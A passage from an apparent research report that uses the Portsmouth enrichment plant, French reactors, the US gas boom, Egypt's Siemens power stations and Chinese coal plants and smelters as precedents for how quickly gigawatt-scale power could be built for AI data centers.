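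The estimated cost of the cleanup was $107 billion in 2016, and in 2019 the department raised it to between $323 billion and $677 billion, according to the EPA (2025). Cary reported in *Up to $590 billion still needed to clean up Hanford Site* that the upper figure fell by about $51 billion between 2022 and 2025. GAO has suggested that setting the remaining low-activity waste in cement-like grout could save up to $210 billion.

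Wartime haste accounts for only part of this bill, because Hanford went on making plutonium during the Cold War. B Reactor closed permanently in 1968. State officials calculated that the government needed to spend $6.15 billion in fiscal 2026 to meet its cleanup deadlines, according to TriCities Business News (2026). That is about what the whole wartime plant cost to build, in today's money.

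## The first gigawatt-scale industrial loads, 1950–1956

In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the Manhattan Project's plants in 1947, built two uranium plants that each needed far more than a gigawatt. The wartime plants had never drawn close to that much. The new plants resemble AI data centers more closely than the wartime plants do, because each was a huge, constant load that needed its own power stations.

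The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and President Truman responded by ordering work on a hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion, so the program increased the demand for bomb material. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, made that demand more urgent. According to the Department of Energy's *The Role of the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Cold War History* (2017), the existing plants might soon have reached their production limit.

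### Why enrichment needed so much electricity

The new plants used gaseous diffusion, as K-25 did at Oak Ridge. In each stage, about half the uranium gas passes through a porous barrier to the next stage, and the other half returns to the previous one. The gas loses pressure as it crosses the barrier, so another electric compressor has to compress it again. A plant has thousands of these stages, all running at once.

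Compressing the gas also heats it. The cooling towers at the Portsmouth plant in Ohio evaporated 20 million gallons of water a day, which would carry away about 2 gigawatts of heat, roughly as much power as the plant drew. A data center also turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so one that draws as much power needs cooling on the same scale.

The AEC ordered 1,800 megawatts of continuously available power for Portsmouth, almost seven times the average that Reed calculated for all of Oak Ridge in its busiest wartime month. Over a year, 1,800 megawatts comes to about 15.8 billion kilowatt-hours, or nearly 6 percent of what American power stations generated annually between 1943 and 1945.

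By 1957 the AEC was using 6.7 percent of the country's electricity, according to Richard Rhodes's *Dark Sun*, a history of the hydrogen bomb. The figure is not official, but it is plausible given the size of the plants. Rhodes adds that building the new complexes took more than 11 percent of annual American nickel production and 34 percent of stainless steel.

### Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River

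The AEC first enlarged Oak Ridge. Builders started an extension called K-29 in August 1949, and it was fully operational by January 1951, about 17 months later, according to the K-25 History Center's *Cold War Expansion*. K-25 had taken about 22 months just to become useful, but K-29 was a smaller job that added stages to a working plant.

In October 1950 the AEC chose a former explosives works near Paducah, Kentucky, for its second diffusion site. The government already owned the land, which saved time. The Department of Energy's *Paducah Background* says the plant began producing enriched uranium in 1952 and construction finished in 1954. First output therefore came between 14 and 26 months after the AEC chose the site. EECAP's *Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant Information* dates full operation to 1955.

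*Paducah Background* dates the start of construction to October 1951, but the Historical Marker Project puts it early that year. The earlier date is more likely, since an October start would have left at most 14 months before the first output. Work on two power stations for the plant, the Tennessee Valley Authority's Shawnee and the privately owned Joppa, began at about the same time. At its peak the plant used 3,000 megawatts, though it may have reached that level only after upgrades.

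More than 25,000 construction workers built the billion-dollar plant, according to the McCracken County Public Library's *Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant*. Repeated strikes and a housing shortage delayed construction, and the AEC took both into account when it chose its third site.

The AEC also built the Savannah River Plant in South Carolina, which made plutonium and heavy water, according to OSTI's *Division of Construction Photographs*. Like Hanford, it used reactors, which release energy instead of consuming it, so it is a weaker precedent for supplying a large electrical load than the diffusion plants are.

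### Choosing a site in Ohio

In June 1951, ten months before it announced the expansion, the AEC asked its Oak Ridge staff to start planning a third diffusion plant. It wanted a site at least 150 miles from both Oak Ridge and Paducah, so that one attack could not destroy all three plants. By December it had narrowed the search to seven areas. Only the three in the Ohio Valley had enough electricity to start the plant before its own power stations were ready.

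Portsmouth was at first the weakest of the three sites, because it had poor roads and was far from a large city. But business and civic groups in Louisville protested against an atomic plant, and wage disputes caused work stoppages at another AEC site near Cincinnati. The AEC had already picked its builder, Peter Kiewit Sons' Company, and told it to negotiate with unions in all three places. The Portsmouth unions wanted the jobs and offered better terms. Local businesses and churches also wrote to the AEC in support.

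On 12 August 1952 the AEC announced that it had chosen a tract of farmland about 25 miles north of Portsmouth. The same day, the government filed in court to take the land, to keep speculators from driving up prices. Builders broke ground on 18 November.

| Clock starts at | Lead time to first output (September 1954) | Lead time to full operation (March 1956) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of planning, June 1951 | 39 months | 57 months |
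| Announcement of the expansion, April 1952 | 29 months | 47 months |
| Choice of site, August 1952 | 25 months | 43 months |
| Groundbreaking, November 1952 | 22 months | 40 months |

### Building the plant

The plant was in full operation about six months ahead of the AEC's four-year schedule. It cost $750 million, compared with an estimate of $1.2 billion. Few projects in Flyvbjerg's database finished both on budget and on time. However, the estimate may have been generous, since Congress approved the money before the AEC had chosen a site.

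Portsmouth's three main buildings covered acres of ground, and their miles of piping could not tolerate much settling. Crews moved about 9 million cubic yards of earth to level the site and compacted the fill to strict standards. They fixed the plates that supported the columns as late as they could, to give the foundations time to settle.

One concrete plant served every contractor on the site. It could mix 200 cubic yards an hour and supplied more than 500,000 cubic yards in total. Crews installed the buildings' permanent overhead cranes early and used them to pour concrete and lift heavy equipment. Weather forecasters worked on site so that contractors could cover fresh concrete before it rained.

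The piping was one of the largest jobs. Workers prefabricated more than 100,000 pipe assemblies and 225,000 hangers to hold them, which saved much time and money, according to the PORTS Virtual Museum's *Construction Begins*. The steel pipes had nickel linings to resist the corrosive gas. Workers dipped each section in cleaning chemicals and sealed the ends until welders were ready to join it. At the peak the site had 1,200 welders, each of whom had to pass tests for particular kinds of work.

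The designers divided the plant into units that could start separately, as K-25's had done. Kiewit handed over the first unit in September 1954, and operators began enriching uranium there while construction continued elsewhere in the same buildings. This gave the AEC 18 months of partial production before the whole plant was ready. The owner of an AI campus can do much the same by opening one data hall at a time.

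### Two power stations for one customer

No utility in the region had 1,800 megawatts to spare. On 1 October 1952 a group of private utilities and their parent companies formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation to supply the plant. The corporation built two coal-fired stations on the Ohio River, the 1,085-megawatt Kyger Creek in Ohio and the 1,303-megawatt Clifty Creek in Indiana. They were the largest power stations private industry had built.

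The two stations had eleven generating units of the same size, five at Kyger Creek and six at Clifty Creek. Each unit had a single boiler, and nobody had operated such large units at that pressure and temperature before. The enrichment process was well proven by then, so the power stations were probably the greater technical risk. Repeating one design let the company spread the engineering work over eleven units, but a serious design fault could have affected them all.

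Law Insider's *Exhibit 10.6* (1952) reproduces the power contract, with amendments up to 1993, and gives planned dates for most of the units. The actual dates below come from the Department of Energy, the company and Global Energy Monitor's *Indiana-Kentucky Electric Corporation*.

| Unit | Kyger Creek, planned | Kyger Creek, actual | Clifty Creek, planned | Clifty Creek, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
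| 1 | Not given | February 1955 | Not given | February 1955 |
| 2 | Not given | 1955 | April 1955 | 1955 |
| 3 | September 1955 | 1955 | August 1955 | 1955 |
| 4 | January 1956 | 1955 | November 1955 | 1955 |
| 5 | April 1956 | 1955 | February 1956 | 1955 |
| 6 | – | – | June 1956 | 1956 |

The first units started 28 months after the company was formed. The last, the sixth at Clifty Creek, started at least 39 months after formation, or 44 if it was on schedule. It may have been early, as the fifth unit at each station was.

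At the peak of construction, about 2,400 skilled workers were building Kyger Creek and about 3,000 were building Clifty Creek. The company spent roughly $385 million on the stations and power lines, about half what the AEC spent on the enrichment plant.

The lines ran at 330,000 volts, equal to the highest voltage in the United States at the time. A higher voltage carries the same power with less current, so less energy is lost as heat. Each circuit could carry about a gigawatt over 50 to 75 miles, and the plant had several, so it could lose one and keep running. The finished network had 1,558 steel towers, and the plant's switchyards needed the largest oil-filled circuit breakers ever used in the country.

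### Starting on borrowed power

The enrichment plant began production five months before either station did. In the meantime, it used power from the utilities' existing stations. The contract required the company to provide up to 465 megawatts of this "interim power," and the AEC forecast how its needs would grow. Less than three weeks after groundbreaking, the company had run temporary lines to the site and was supplying electricity for construction.

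| Date | Forecast demand |
|---|---|
| 1 August 1954 | 27 megawatts |
| 15 August 1954 | 102 megawatts |
| 1 January 1955 | 382 megawatts |
| 1 February 1955 | 457 megawatts |
| 1 March 1955 | 517 megawatts |
| 1 August 1955 | 881 megawatts |
| 1 October 1955 | 1,025 megawatts |
| 15 March 1956 | 1,444 megawatts |
| 1 November 1956 | 1,800 megawatts |

The forecast stayed just below the 465-megawatt limit until February 1955, when the first two generating units started. The plant would have needed them by March. The company also planned to finish the first high-voltage line in August 1954, well before a new station could use it, because the lines also connected the plant to the utilities' networks.

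The AEC expected Portsmouth to need a gigawatt by October 1955, a little over 34 months after groundbreaking. The plant may have reached that level sooner, since it was fully operating early. Its timeline falls within the 12 to 43 months that Epoch AI gives for today's data centers, even though the utilities had to build more than two gigawatts of new generating capacity for the plant.

More construction workers might not have sped up Portsmouth much. The power company expected each generating unit to supply 200 megawatts, and the seventh was due in November 1955. Seven units and the 465 megawatts of interim power would supply 1,865 megawatts, barely enough to run the whole plant. On that schedule, Kiewit could have reached full operation at most about four months earlier, because the plant would not have had enough electricity before then.

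### Why the utilities agreed to build

A power station built for one customer is a risky investment, because the customer may leave before the owner has paid off its debts. Aircraft manufacturers had the same worry in 1940, and the government paid for most of their factories. At Portsmouth, the government instead left the power stations in private hands and promised to buy their output.

The contract, signed on 15 October 1952, reduced the utilities' risk in several ways.

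- **A long commitment.** It ran for 25 years, and the buyer was the federal government.
- **Payment for capacity.** The AEC paid a demand charge, which is a fee for having capacity available, as well as a charge for the energy it used. In the amended contract, the demand charge is based on the company's costs.
- **Protection against cancellation.** The government could cancel, but it would have to pay charges for doing so.
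- **Another use for the electricity.** The utilities could take any power that the plant did not need.
- **Help with suppliers.** The AEC promised to use its best efforts to get the company priority for materials and equipment.

With these terms, the company could borrow nearly all of its capital from banks and other institutions. The utilities expected to contribute no more than $20 million of their own money, about 5 percent of the eventual investment.

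The company also had spare capacity in case of breakdowns. Its eleven units had an expected capability of 2,200 megawatts, so if two stopped, the other nine could still produce 1,800 megawatts before transmission losses. In an emergency, the utilities would supply extra power from their other stations.

The stations have outlasted their original customer. Enrichment at Portsmouth stopped in 2001, according to the Department of Energy's *Portsmouth Plant History*, and the government's power contract ended in 2003. E&E News' *Two 1950s coal plants defy financial gravity along the Ohio River* reports that a separate agreement among the owners has kept both stations running. That agreement now lasts until 2040. A power station built quickly for a data center could also remain in use long after the data center's first computers are obsolete, even if it is no longer the cheapest source of electricity.

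### Finding workers in peacetime

Construction at Portsmouth employed as many as 22,500 people in 1954. The area had plenty of laborers but few skilled tradespeople. Of the 3,756 pipe fitters and plumbers still on the job when workers were counted that year, 3,681 had moved there from elsewhere. Recruiters looked for engineers and office staff as far away as Boston and Salt Lake City and concentrated on places where another large project was about to finish.

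Turnover was high, as it had been at Hanford. Contractors hired 42,373 people, and half of them had left by the 1954 count. The AEC preferred cooperative unions, but members of the Teamsters union still picketed the site in September 1954, the month the first unit started.

Housing went up more slowly than the plant. The AEC asked the federal housing agency for help as soon as it announced the site, but private builders built most of the permanent housing and had trouble getting water and sewer connections. By early 1953 the AEC was worried about how little had been done. In June 1954, a month after construction employment peaked, the housing agency signed a contract to install another 150 trailers. Many workers found their own housing, and at the peak about 3,700 privately owned trailers stood in the surrounding counties. By August 1955 the new housing projects had 650 vacancies.

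### What a proven process changed

Portsmouth's designers already knew how to make the barrier, so the plant avoided the trouble K-25 had with it. They used only five types of stage, which made the equipment cheaper to design without wasting too much power. They also matched the capacity of the enlarged Oak Ridge plant with nearly 800 fewer stages. The operating company, a subsidiary of the tire maker Goodyear, sent key staff to learn at Oak Ridge and Paducah, according to the PORTS Virtual Museum's *Goodyear Atomic Takes Over Operations*.

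Portsmouth took 22 months from groundbreaking to first output, slightly longer than K-25's 20. Portsmouth was a much larger load, and the AEC was under less pressure than it had been at Paducah. Knowing how to build the plant made its cost and schedule more predictable, but it did not bring first output sooner than in wartime.

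## Power stations built under pressure, 1974–2018

The utilities that supplied Portsmouth needed at least 39 months to finish 2.4 gigawatts of coal-fired capacity for one customer. Since then, several countries have wanted new power stations quickly. France turned to nuclear power after the oil shock of 1973, American companies built gas plants at a record rate around 2002, and Egypt added 14.4 gigawatts after a series of blackouts. All three countries raised their build rate far more than they shortened the time needed to build a single large station.

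### France's reactors

The price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, when France was using a great deal of imported oil to make electricity. In March 1974 its prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced that the state would order about 13 gigawatts of nuclear capacity within two years. A single state-owned utility, Électricité de France, ordered the reactors from one company, Framatome, which supplied them in long series based on an American design.

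France poured the first concrete for nine reactors in 1975. It connected seven reactors to the grid in 1980 and eight in 1981, about 13 gigawatts in two years. Each took a little over five years from first concrete, about as long as a reactor in China takes today. The program was fast because France built so many reactors at once. In early 1980 it had more than 30 gigawatts under construction, which, at about five years per reactor, meant finishing 6 gigawatts or more each year.

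France did not build later reactors faster as it gained experience. The last four, which used a larger and newer design, took roughly 9 to 13 years each. By then, demand had grown more slowly than planners expected, so France had more nuclear capacity than it needed and little reason to rush.

### The American gas boom

The American boom in gas plants happened without an emergency program. In the 1990s, federal and state governments opened much of the electricity business to competition, and independent companies began building gas plants to sell power at market prices. Gas was cheap, and the new plants were efficient and fairly quick to build. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives gas plants a construction time of under two years, not counting planning and permits.

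According to Epoch AI, the United States gained a net 250 gigawatts of gas capacity from 2000 to 2010, an average of 25 gigawatts a year. Growth was uneven, with companies adding about 57 gigawatts in 2002 alone.

Turbines were the scarce item, so developers reserved places in manufacturers' production schedules years ahead, often before they had a site. Some sold their places to others. Reserving early let developers start quickly once they had permits, but it also committed them to plants that depended on optimistic forecasts. When too many plants opened at once, electricity prices fell, while gas became more expensive. Developers canceled turbine orders and paid penalties. NRG Energy and Mirant, two of the largest independent producers, filed for bankruptcy in 2003, and Calpine followed in 2005. Most of the plants survived under new owners or after their debts were restructured, so lenders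 and shareholders bore much of the cost of building too many.

### Attaka, from contract to power in 159 days

Egypt began from a worse position. In the summer of 2014, according to Siemens' *The Egypt Megaproject*, its power stations were producing only 70 percent of their rated 30 gigawatts, or about 21 gigawatts. Yaqoub (2022), in *Egypt spends billions on electricity surplus*, puts demand that year at about 26 gigawatts, which left the country short by about a fifth of what it needed. At full output, its stations could have met that demand. Many were old, and Power Magazine's *TOP PLANT* lists natural gas shortages among the other causes. New power stations could replace worn-out machines, but they would also need gas.

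In December 2014 Egypt's government adopted an emergency plan to add 3.6 gigawatts during 2015. The best-known plant in the plan was Attaka, near Suez, with four gas turbines totaling about 650 megawatts. The Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric signed the construction contract that month. The first turbine, of 160 megawatts, began supplying the grid on 29 May 2015, 159 days after the contract was signed. All four were running by 7 July, about six and a half months after the signing.

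Some accounts use the 159-day figure more loosely. Patel's *Putting a 650-MW Gas Plant Online in Egypt Within Five Months*, for example, applies it to the whole plant and counts from groundbreaking. The dates in *TOP PLANT* are more convincing, because 159 days before 29 May is 21 December, which falls in the month of the contract.

Elsewedy ordered the turbines from Siemens, the German engineering company, in March 2015, less than three months before the first one ran. Large turbines normally take much longer to make, so Siemens probably had these in stock or nearly finished. The emergency plan also put its new units at existing power stations, so the builders did not have to search for land. About 1,500 people worked on the plant, and the government, including the army, helped get equipment through customs and to the site.

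Attaka was not the only plant built quickly in Egypt. In 2015 another Egyptian builder, Orascom Construction, finished 1,500 megawatts at two other sites in under eight months, according to Power Magazine's *Egypt Megaproject*.

### Why the first plants were so quick

The plants at Attaka and Orascom's two sites were all simple-cycle. In a simple-cycle plant, a gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air, and the hot gas spins the turbine and a generator. The exhaust goes up a chimney, still very hot. A combined-cycle plant sends the exhaust through a boiler first, and the steam drives a second turbine.

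Siemens later sold Egypt generating blocks that each combined two 400-megawatt gas turbines with one steam turbine.

| | Simple cycle | Combined cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | 800 MW | 800 MW |
| Steam turbine | – | 400 MW |
| Total from the same fuel | 800 MW | 1,200 MW |
| Share of the fuel's energy turned into electricity | About 41% | About 61% |

A simple-cycle plant burns about 50% more gas per unit of electricity than a combined-cycle plant. It is quicker to build because the gas turbine comes from the factory as one large machine, while the steam equipment in a combined-cycle plant takes much more work on site. Each boiler for the Siemens stations contained about 14,000 tubes, each around 20 meters long. A steam turbine also needs a condenser to turn its steam back into water, and a supply of cooling water or air.

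An owner in a hurry can run the gas turbines first and add the steam equipment later. Attaka's owner planned to spend $360 million on such a conversion, which would raise the plant's capacity from 640 to 960 megawatts. Orascom has already converted its two plants, raising capacity from 1,500 to 2,250 megawatts. This approach would also suit a data center that needs some power quickly and can accept high fuel bills for a year or two.

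### Testing the 27.5 months

While Attaka was under construction, Egypt negotiated a far larger order, and on 3 June 2015 it signed contracts with Siemens, Elsewedy and Orascom for three combined-cycle stations of 4.8 gigawatts each. They were to be built at Beni Suef on the Nile, at Burullus on the Mediterranean coast, and near the new capital Egypt was building east of Cairo. Each station had four 1,200-megawatt blocks. Siemens' *Completion of world's largest combined cycle power plants in record time* (2018) gives the construction time for all 14.4 gigawatts as 27.5 months.

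*The Egypt Megaproject* gives two starting points for the 27.5 months, the contract in one passage and financial close in another. The figure can't run from the contract, because the stations opened on 24 July 2018, almost 38 months after the signing. Financial close, when the loans are final and the borrower can draw on them, came on 30 December 2015 for Beni Suef and on 31 March 2016 for the other two stations. Only the March 2016 date fits the figure.

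| Clock starts at | Lead time to the first 4.8 GW (January 2017) | Lead time to the opening of all 14.4 GW (July 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| First agreement, March 2015 | 22 months | 40 months |
| Contract, June 2015 | 19 months | 38 months |
| Financial close at Beni Suef, December 2015 | 13 months | 31 months |
| Financial close at the other two, March 2016 | 10 months | 28 months |

Siemens timed its two records from different starting points. It counted the 18 months for the first 4.8 gigawatts from the contract, and the time for the full 14.4 gigawatts from the last financial close.

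Siemens' contract in Egypt gave it 38 months to deliver everything, counted from when the financing had closed and the advance payments had arrived (Siemens, 2015). Power Progress' *Siemens Committed To Egypt And Middle East* (2018) reports that the builders finished about ten months early on that count. But work began before the loans were in place. The first gas turbine reached an Egyptian port in March 2016, so Siemens had started making it well before the start of the 27.5 months counted under the contract.

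The completion date is also a little uncertain. In early 2017 Siemens expected to complete the stations in May 2018, and the July date is when a ceremony was held with the president. By December 2018 the builders had handed over Beni Suef to its owner, but not the other two stations.

Siemens says that one 1,200-megawatt block normally takes about 30 months to build. Even by its own clock, then, it shortened the work by only 8 percent. Beni Suef opened 31 months after its own loans closed, which was no quicker than normal. The achievement was in building twelve blocks at once:

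- One block in 30 months: 1,200 ÷ 30 = 40 megawatts a month
- Twelve blocks in 27.5 months: 14,400 ÷ 27.5 ≈ 524 megawatts a month

Output per month rose about thirteenfold, almost entirely because there were more blocks. An Elsewedy executive told Power Magazine that such plants are supposed to take four to five years. The result would look much better against that baseline, but he may have been including planning and negotiations, or referring to a whole 4.8-gigawatt station.

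The first 4.8 gigawatts of Egypt's new capacity are a stronger record for speed than the full project. Twelve gas turbines were running in simple cycle 19 months after the contract, a schedule Siemens had described beforehand as six months faster than the world benchmark, according to Modern Power Systems' *H-class units for Egypt's mega project* (2016). The first steam turbine had left its German factory only a month earlier, in December 2016. The builders did not wait for the steam equipment, so Egypt got a third of its new capacity in half the total time.

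### What made the schedule possible

Egypt negotiated directly with Siemens and its partners, and they signed contracts only about three months after reaching a first agreement at an investment conference in March 2015. Elsewedy spent two of those months settling the terms and the technical details of each unit at Beni Suef. Siemens had been studying the Egyptian power system for more than two years, so it knew roughly what to offer. Dealing with one supplier gave Egypt fewer prices to compare, though it doesn't seem to have overpaid. The three stations cost €6 billion, or about €420 per kilowatt. Epoch AI puts the cost of a gas plant at around $900 per kilowatt, roughly twice as much.

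Raising the money took longer than negotiating the contracts. KfW IPEX-Bank's *Combined Cycle (COGAS) power plants for Egypt* (2016) describes a €3.5 billion loan from 17 banks, with export insurance from the German government and a guarantee from Egypt's finance ministry. Other lenders brought the total to more than 30 banks. MEED's *Siemens gets bank guarantees for Egypt power project* reports that the loans ran for 15 years, covered 85 percent of the price and gave Egypt three years before repayments began. The last loan closed almost ten months after the contract. A government spending its own money could have skipped much of this stage, as the United States did when it paid for aircraft factories in 1940.

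Siemens could fill the order only because its factories had spare capacity. It had 18 months to make 24 gas turbines, 12 steam turbines and 36 generators in Berlin, Mülheim and Charlotte, North Carolina, while a sister company in South Korea made the boilers. Egypt's 24 gas turbines were more than a quarter of the about 90 of this class that Siemens had under contract worldwide in December 2018. A buyer who wanted 24 large turbines in 2026 would have to join a long queue.

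Siemens and its partners used one basic design at all three sites and finalized the engineering in less than three months. But the new capital is in the desert, so its station has to cool its steam with air, while Beni Suef and Burullus use water. Crews at Beni Suef cut 1.75 million cubic meters of rock out of a hilltop in about five months. At Burullus they drove more than 12,000 piles into wet, salty ground and built a port so that ships could deliver the heaviest machines.

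Burullus finished first, according to Orascom Construction (2018), even though it had started last and had the worst ground. The builder had an interest in saying so, but the result suggests that site work was not what delayed the stations. Equipment deliveries and the testing of finished blocks are more likely causes.

At the peak, about 24,500 people worked on the three sites, some at night, and 95 percent of them were Egyptian. Egypt already had many construction workers, and its two builders could move people from other projects. Hanford and Portsmouth, by contrast, had to recruit most of their skilled workers from far away and house them. Finding 600 people to run the Egyptian stations was harder. Siemens rejected most applicants and trained the rest for six months in Egypt and Germany during construction.

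Safety does not seem to have suffered. An Elsewedy executive reported no deaths and three injuries that caused lost working time in more than 42 million hours of work at Beni Suef.

The government helped with transport and permits throughout. It also needed new high-voltage substations, because the stations could not deliver their power without them. Siemens says it had the first three substations ready ten months after signing the contracts for them, in time for the first 4.8 gigawatts.

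### Egypt and the five-year figure

In the same study of AI's growth, Epoch AI found that the most recent American power stations above 3 gigawatts took around five years to build. A data center campus of that size might need its own station. Each of the three Egyptian stations was 50% larger, and all three were finished within 38 months of the contract.

The two results are compatible because little evidence supports the five-year figure. Epoch AI found only two American stations above 3 gigawatts built since 2000, and it gives dates for just one, the gas-fired West County Energy Center in Florida. That plant received its construction permit in March 2006 and finished its third unit in July 2011, 64 months later. The utility brought the units into service one after another as its customers needed them, so it was not trying to finish all three as early as possible.

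One large American station took about five years at an ordinary pace. A government in a hurry can finish in a little over three years from the contract, as Egypt did, if it can get the turbines. Epoch AI estimates that a rapid expansion of gas or solar power could take three to five years from the decision. Egypt's time is at the fast end of that range and includes no allowance for lawsuits or objections from neighbors.

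The owner of a one-gigawatt campus could start with three of the large gas turbines used in Egypt's 4.8-gigawatt stations. Together they would produce 1.2 gigawatts in simple cycle. Egypt's experience suggests that turbines built to order take about 19 months from contract to power, and that smaller ones already in stock take perhaps six.

### Too many power stations and too little gas

Egypt ended its shortage of power stations but built far more than it needed. In September 2018 it had almost 50 gigawatts of capacity, according to the energy newsletter MEES, while its peak demand had only recently passed 30. Yaqoub found that by mid-2020 capacity had reached 59.5 gigawatts and peak demand was still no higher than 31. After allowing for a normal reserve, she put the surplus at 24 gigawatts. Even without the Siemens stations, Egypt would have had a surplus of almost 10 gigawatts, because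 it had also kept ordering others.

The surplus had some use because the new stations got more electricity from each unit of gas than the old ones. Siemens expected them to save more than $1 billion a year in fuel. But 51 of the 91 plants on the grid were running at half their capacity in 2020, up from 19 in 2015.

The debts of Egypt's state electricity company rose from 82 billion Egyptian pounds in 2014 to 282 billion in 2020, and its yearly financing costs rose from 15 billion to 51 billion. These figures exaggerate the extra borrowing because the pound lost about half its value in November 2016, which roughly doubled the cost in pounds of any loan in euros or dollars. The devaluation still made the debt harder to repay, since the company's customers paid in pounds. The government later put at least one of the three Siemens stations up for sale to raise foreign currency, according to the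 Middle East Institute.

Some Egyptians got little benefit from the new capacity. The number of transformers rose by only 21 percent between 2014 and 2020, while generating capacity rose by 85 percent. A resident of a Nile Delta village told Yaqoub that the power sometimes failed for nearly ten hours a day in summer, and blamed a lack of transformers there.

Nationwide blackouts returned in the summer of 2023, when the government began cutting off customers for up to two hours at a time. MEED's *Familiar realities threaten Egypt's energy ambitions* (2024) says the country had close to 60 gigawatts of capacity but could not obtain enough fuel to run more than about 36. The government also wanted to save gas for export because it was short of dollars. Almost half the country's gas came from one offshore field, Zohr, and officials played down its production problems, according to Habib, a researcher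 at the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies.

Planners in 2015 knew that fuel shortages had contributed to the 2014 power cuts, but most of what they built burned gas. They could not have known exactly how much gas the Zohr field would produce, since drillers discovered it only that August.

Egypt was still managing the shortage in 2026. Egypt Independent's *Egypt guarantees a summer free of power cuts* (2026) reported that in June the petroleum ministry promised a summer without power cuts and relied on terminals that turn imported liquefied gas back into vapor. By October gas had become so expensive that power stations were switching to fuel oil, Egypt Independent's *Egypt turns to natural gas alternatives for powering electricity plants* (2026) reported. A data center with its own gas turbines would face the same risk if its owner secured them before the pipeline and the gas.

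## Chinese industrial construction, 2000–2026

Egypt ordered its twelve large generating blocks once, whereas China has ordered on a larger scale nearly every year for two decades. China's record therefore shows how a steady flow of work affects construction times. Qin, Shearer and Schaepe (2026), in *Built to peak*, count 78 gigawatts of coal-fired capacity that entered service in 2025, including 52 generating units of at least a gigawatt, an average of one a week.

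| Facility | Power | Start | Finish | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu'an coal station, two units | 1.2 GW generated | Construction, September 2012 | Operation, March 2014 | 18 months |
| Coal plants that opened in 2025 | 78 GW generated | Permits, mostly 2022–2023 | Operation, 2025 | Roughly 2–3 years |
| Reactors, 2012–2021 | About 1 GW each, generated | Construction | Completion | 6 years on average |
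| Hami–Zhengzhou power line | 8 GW carried | Construction, May 2012 | Operation, January 2014 | 20 months |
| Changji–Guquan power line | 12 GW carried | Construction, January 2016 | Operation, September 2019 | 44 months |
| Wanji aluminum smelter, Xinjiang | 0.85 GW consumed | Construction, February 2026 | Production, December 2027 (planned) | 22 months (planned) |
| Huanghe Xinye aluminum smelter, Qinghai | 0.81 GW consumed | Construction, July 2027 (planned) | Operation, December 2028 (planned) | 17 months (planned) |

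### Coal plants, reactors and power lines

The Lu'an dates come from *Influence of Flue Gas Injection on the Long-Term Durability*, a paper about the concrete in the station's cooling tower. It mentions the schedule only in passing and does not define the start of construction, so the 18 months may exclude early site work. The plants that opened in 2025 better show the usual pace. Qin and colleagues trace them to a rush of permits in 2022 and 2023, after power shortages alarmed officials. Similar coal plants in South Korea take more than five years to build.

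Many of the new units are also built beside existing ones. Enerdata's *China begins construction of two 1 GW USC coal-fired power units* describes a pair in Guangdong at a station that already had four units totaling 2,520 megawatts. An owner expanding a working station does not have to look for land and probably already has a coal supply and a grid connection.

Reactors take much longer. The U.S. Energy Information Administration (2026) reports that those China built between 2012 and 2021 took six years on average, compared with about nine years worldwide, and that China's more recent ones take five to seven. In May 2026 China had 36 reactors under construction, totaling 38.9 gigawatts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *China’s nuclear power capacity nearly doubled in 10 years* (2026). At six years each, China would finish about 6.5 gigawatts a year. But it added only 1.1 gigawatts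 of nuclear capacity in 2025 and 2.2 in the first half of 2026.

The gap arises because the formula assumes a steady pace. A reactor that opened in 2025 probably began construction around 2019, and China had approved almost no new reactors in the three years before that. The build rate should rise as China finishes the reactors it started later.

China has also built slowly when the design was new. Its first AP1000, an American design, and its first EPR, a French one, each took about nine years from first concrete to grid connection, and both were the first of their design to operate anywhere. Chinese builders had the same banks, officials and workforce for these reactors as for the ones they finished in six years.

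The two power lines in the table use very high voltage direct current to carry electricity from coal, wind and solar plants in the northwest to cities in the east. Hami–Zhengzhou is about 2,200 kilometers long and Changji–Guquan about 3,300. Changji–Guquan took more than twice as long to build, partly because it was the first line to run at 1,100 kilovolts and manufacturers had to develop transformers for it. Both construction times exclude planning and approval.

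The best comparison for Chinese infrastructure more generally is *Does Infrastructure Investment Lead to Economic Growth or Economic Fragility?* (2016), which Flyvbjerg co-wrote. The study found that Chinese road and rail projects took 4.3 years on average, not counting preparation. They went from decision to completion faster, and with smaller schedule overruns, than projects in rich democracies. The study also quotes an account of a 1,300-kilometer railway between Beijing and Shanghai that opened in little more than half the planned five years, while China's first passenger jet and some of its reactors were running late.

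### Aluminum smelters

An aluminum smelter resembles a data center more closely than any power station does. Both need hundreds of megawatts of very reliable electricity at one site. A smelter passes a strong current through rows of identical cells, called pots, to extract aluminum from its oxide. It runs day and night because the contents of the pots freeze within hours if the power fails.

Chinese smelters used an average of 12,875 kilowatt-hours per tonne of aluminum in 2015, according to Fastmarkets' *LME WEEK 2016* (2016). American smelters in the Second World War needed about 22,000. The Wanji smelter in Xinjiang, in China's far west, has a planned output of 580,000 tonnes a year, so its average load will be about:

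580,000 tonnes × 12,875 kilowatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 852,000 kilowatts, or 852 megawatts

At the same rate, a gigawatt is enough for 680,000 tonnes of aluminium a year. CRU's *Industry Report for Project 618* (2025), which the consultancy wrote for a smelting company, says that Chinese output rose from 2 million tonnes in 2000 to 43 million in 2024. The increase required about 60 gigawatts of continuous power. China connected an average of 2.5 gigawatts of new smelters a year, more than the whole Portsmouth enrichment plant needed.

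Most of the individual schedules are plans. SMM's *Wanji Aluminum's $4.6B Green Project Kicks Off in Xinjiang* reported on 28 February 2026 that construction had begun. The project's cost is 4.6 billion yuan, not dollars as in the headline. Production is planned to start in December 2027, according to Argus Media. AlCircle's *China’s Henan Shenhuo Group starts construction of an aluminium smelting project* describes a larger smelter in the southwestern province of Yunnan. It would draw about 1.3 gigawatts at its full capacity of 900,000 tonnes a year. Its owner expected to launch it within two years, with a first phase of half that capacity.

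The project with the shortest planned schedule in the table replaces existing smelting pots. Huanghe Xinye will install 342 large pots and retire 572 smaller ones with the same total output, according to SMM's *Huanghe Xinye to Upgrade 550,000 Tons Electrolytic Cells* (2026). The old pots already have a power supply, so the project avoids the task most likely to delay a new smelter.

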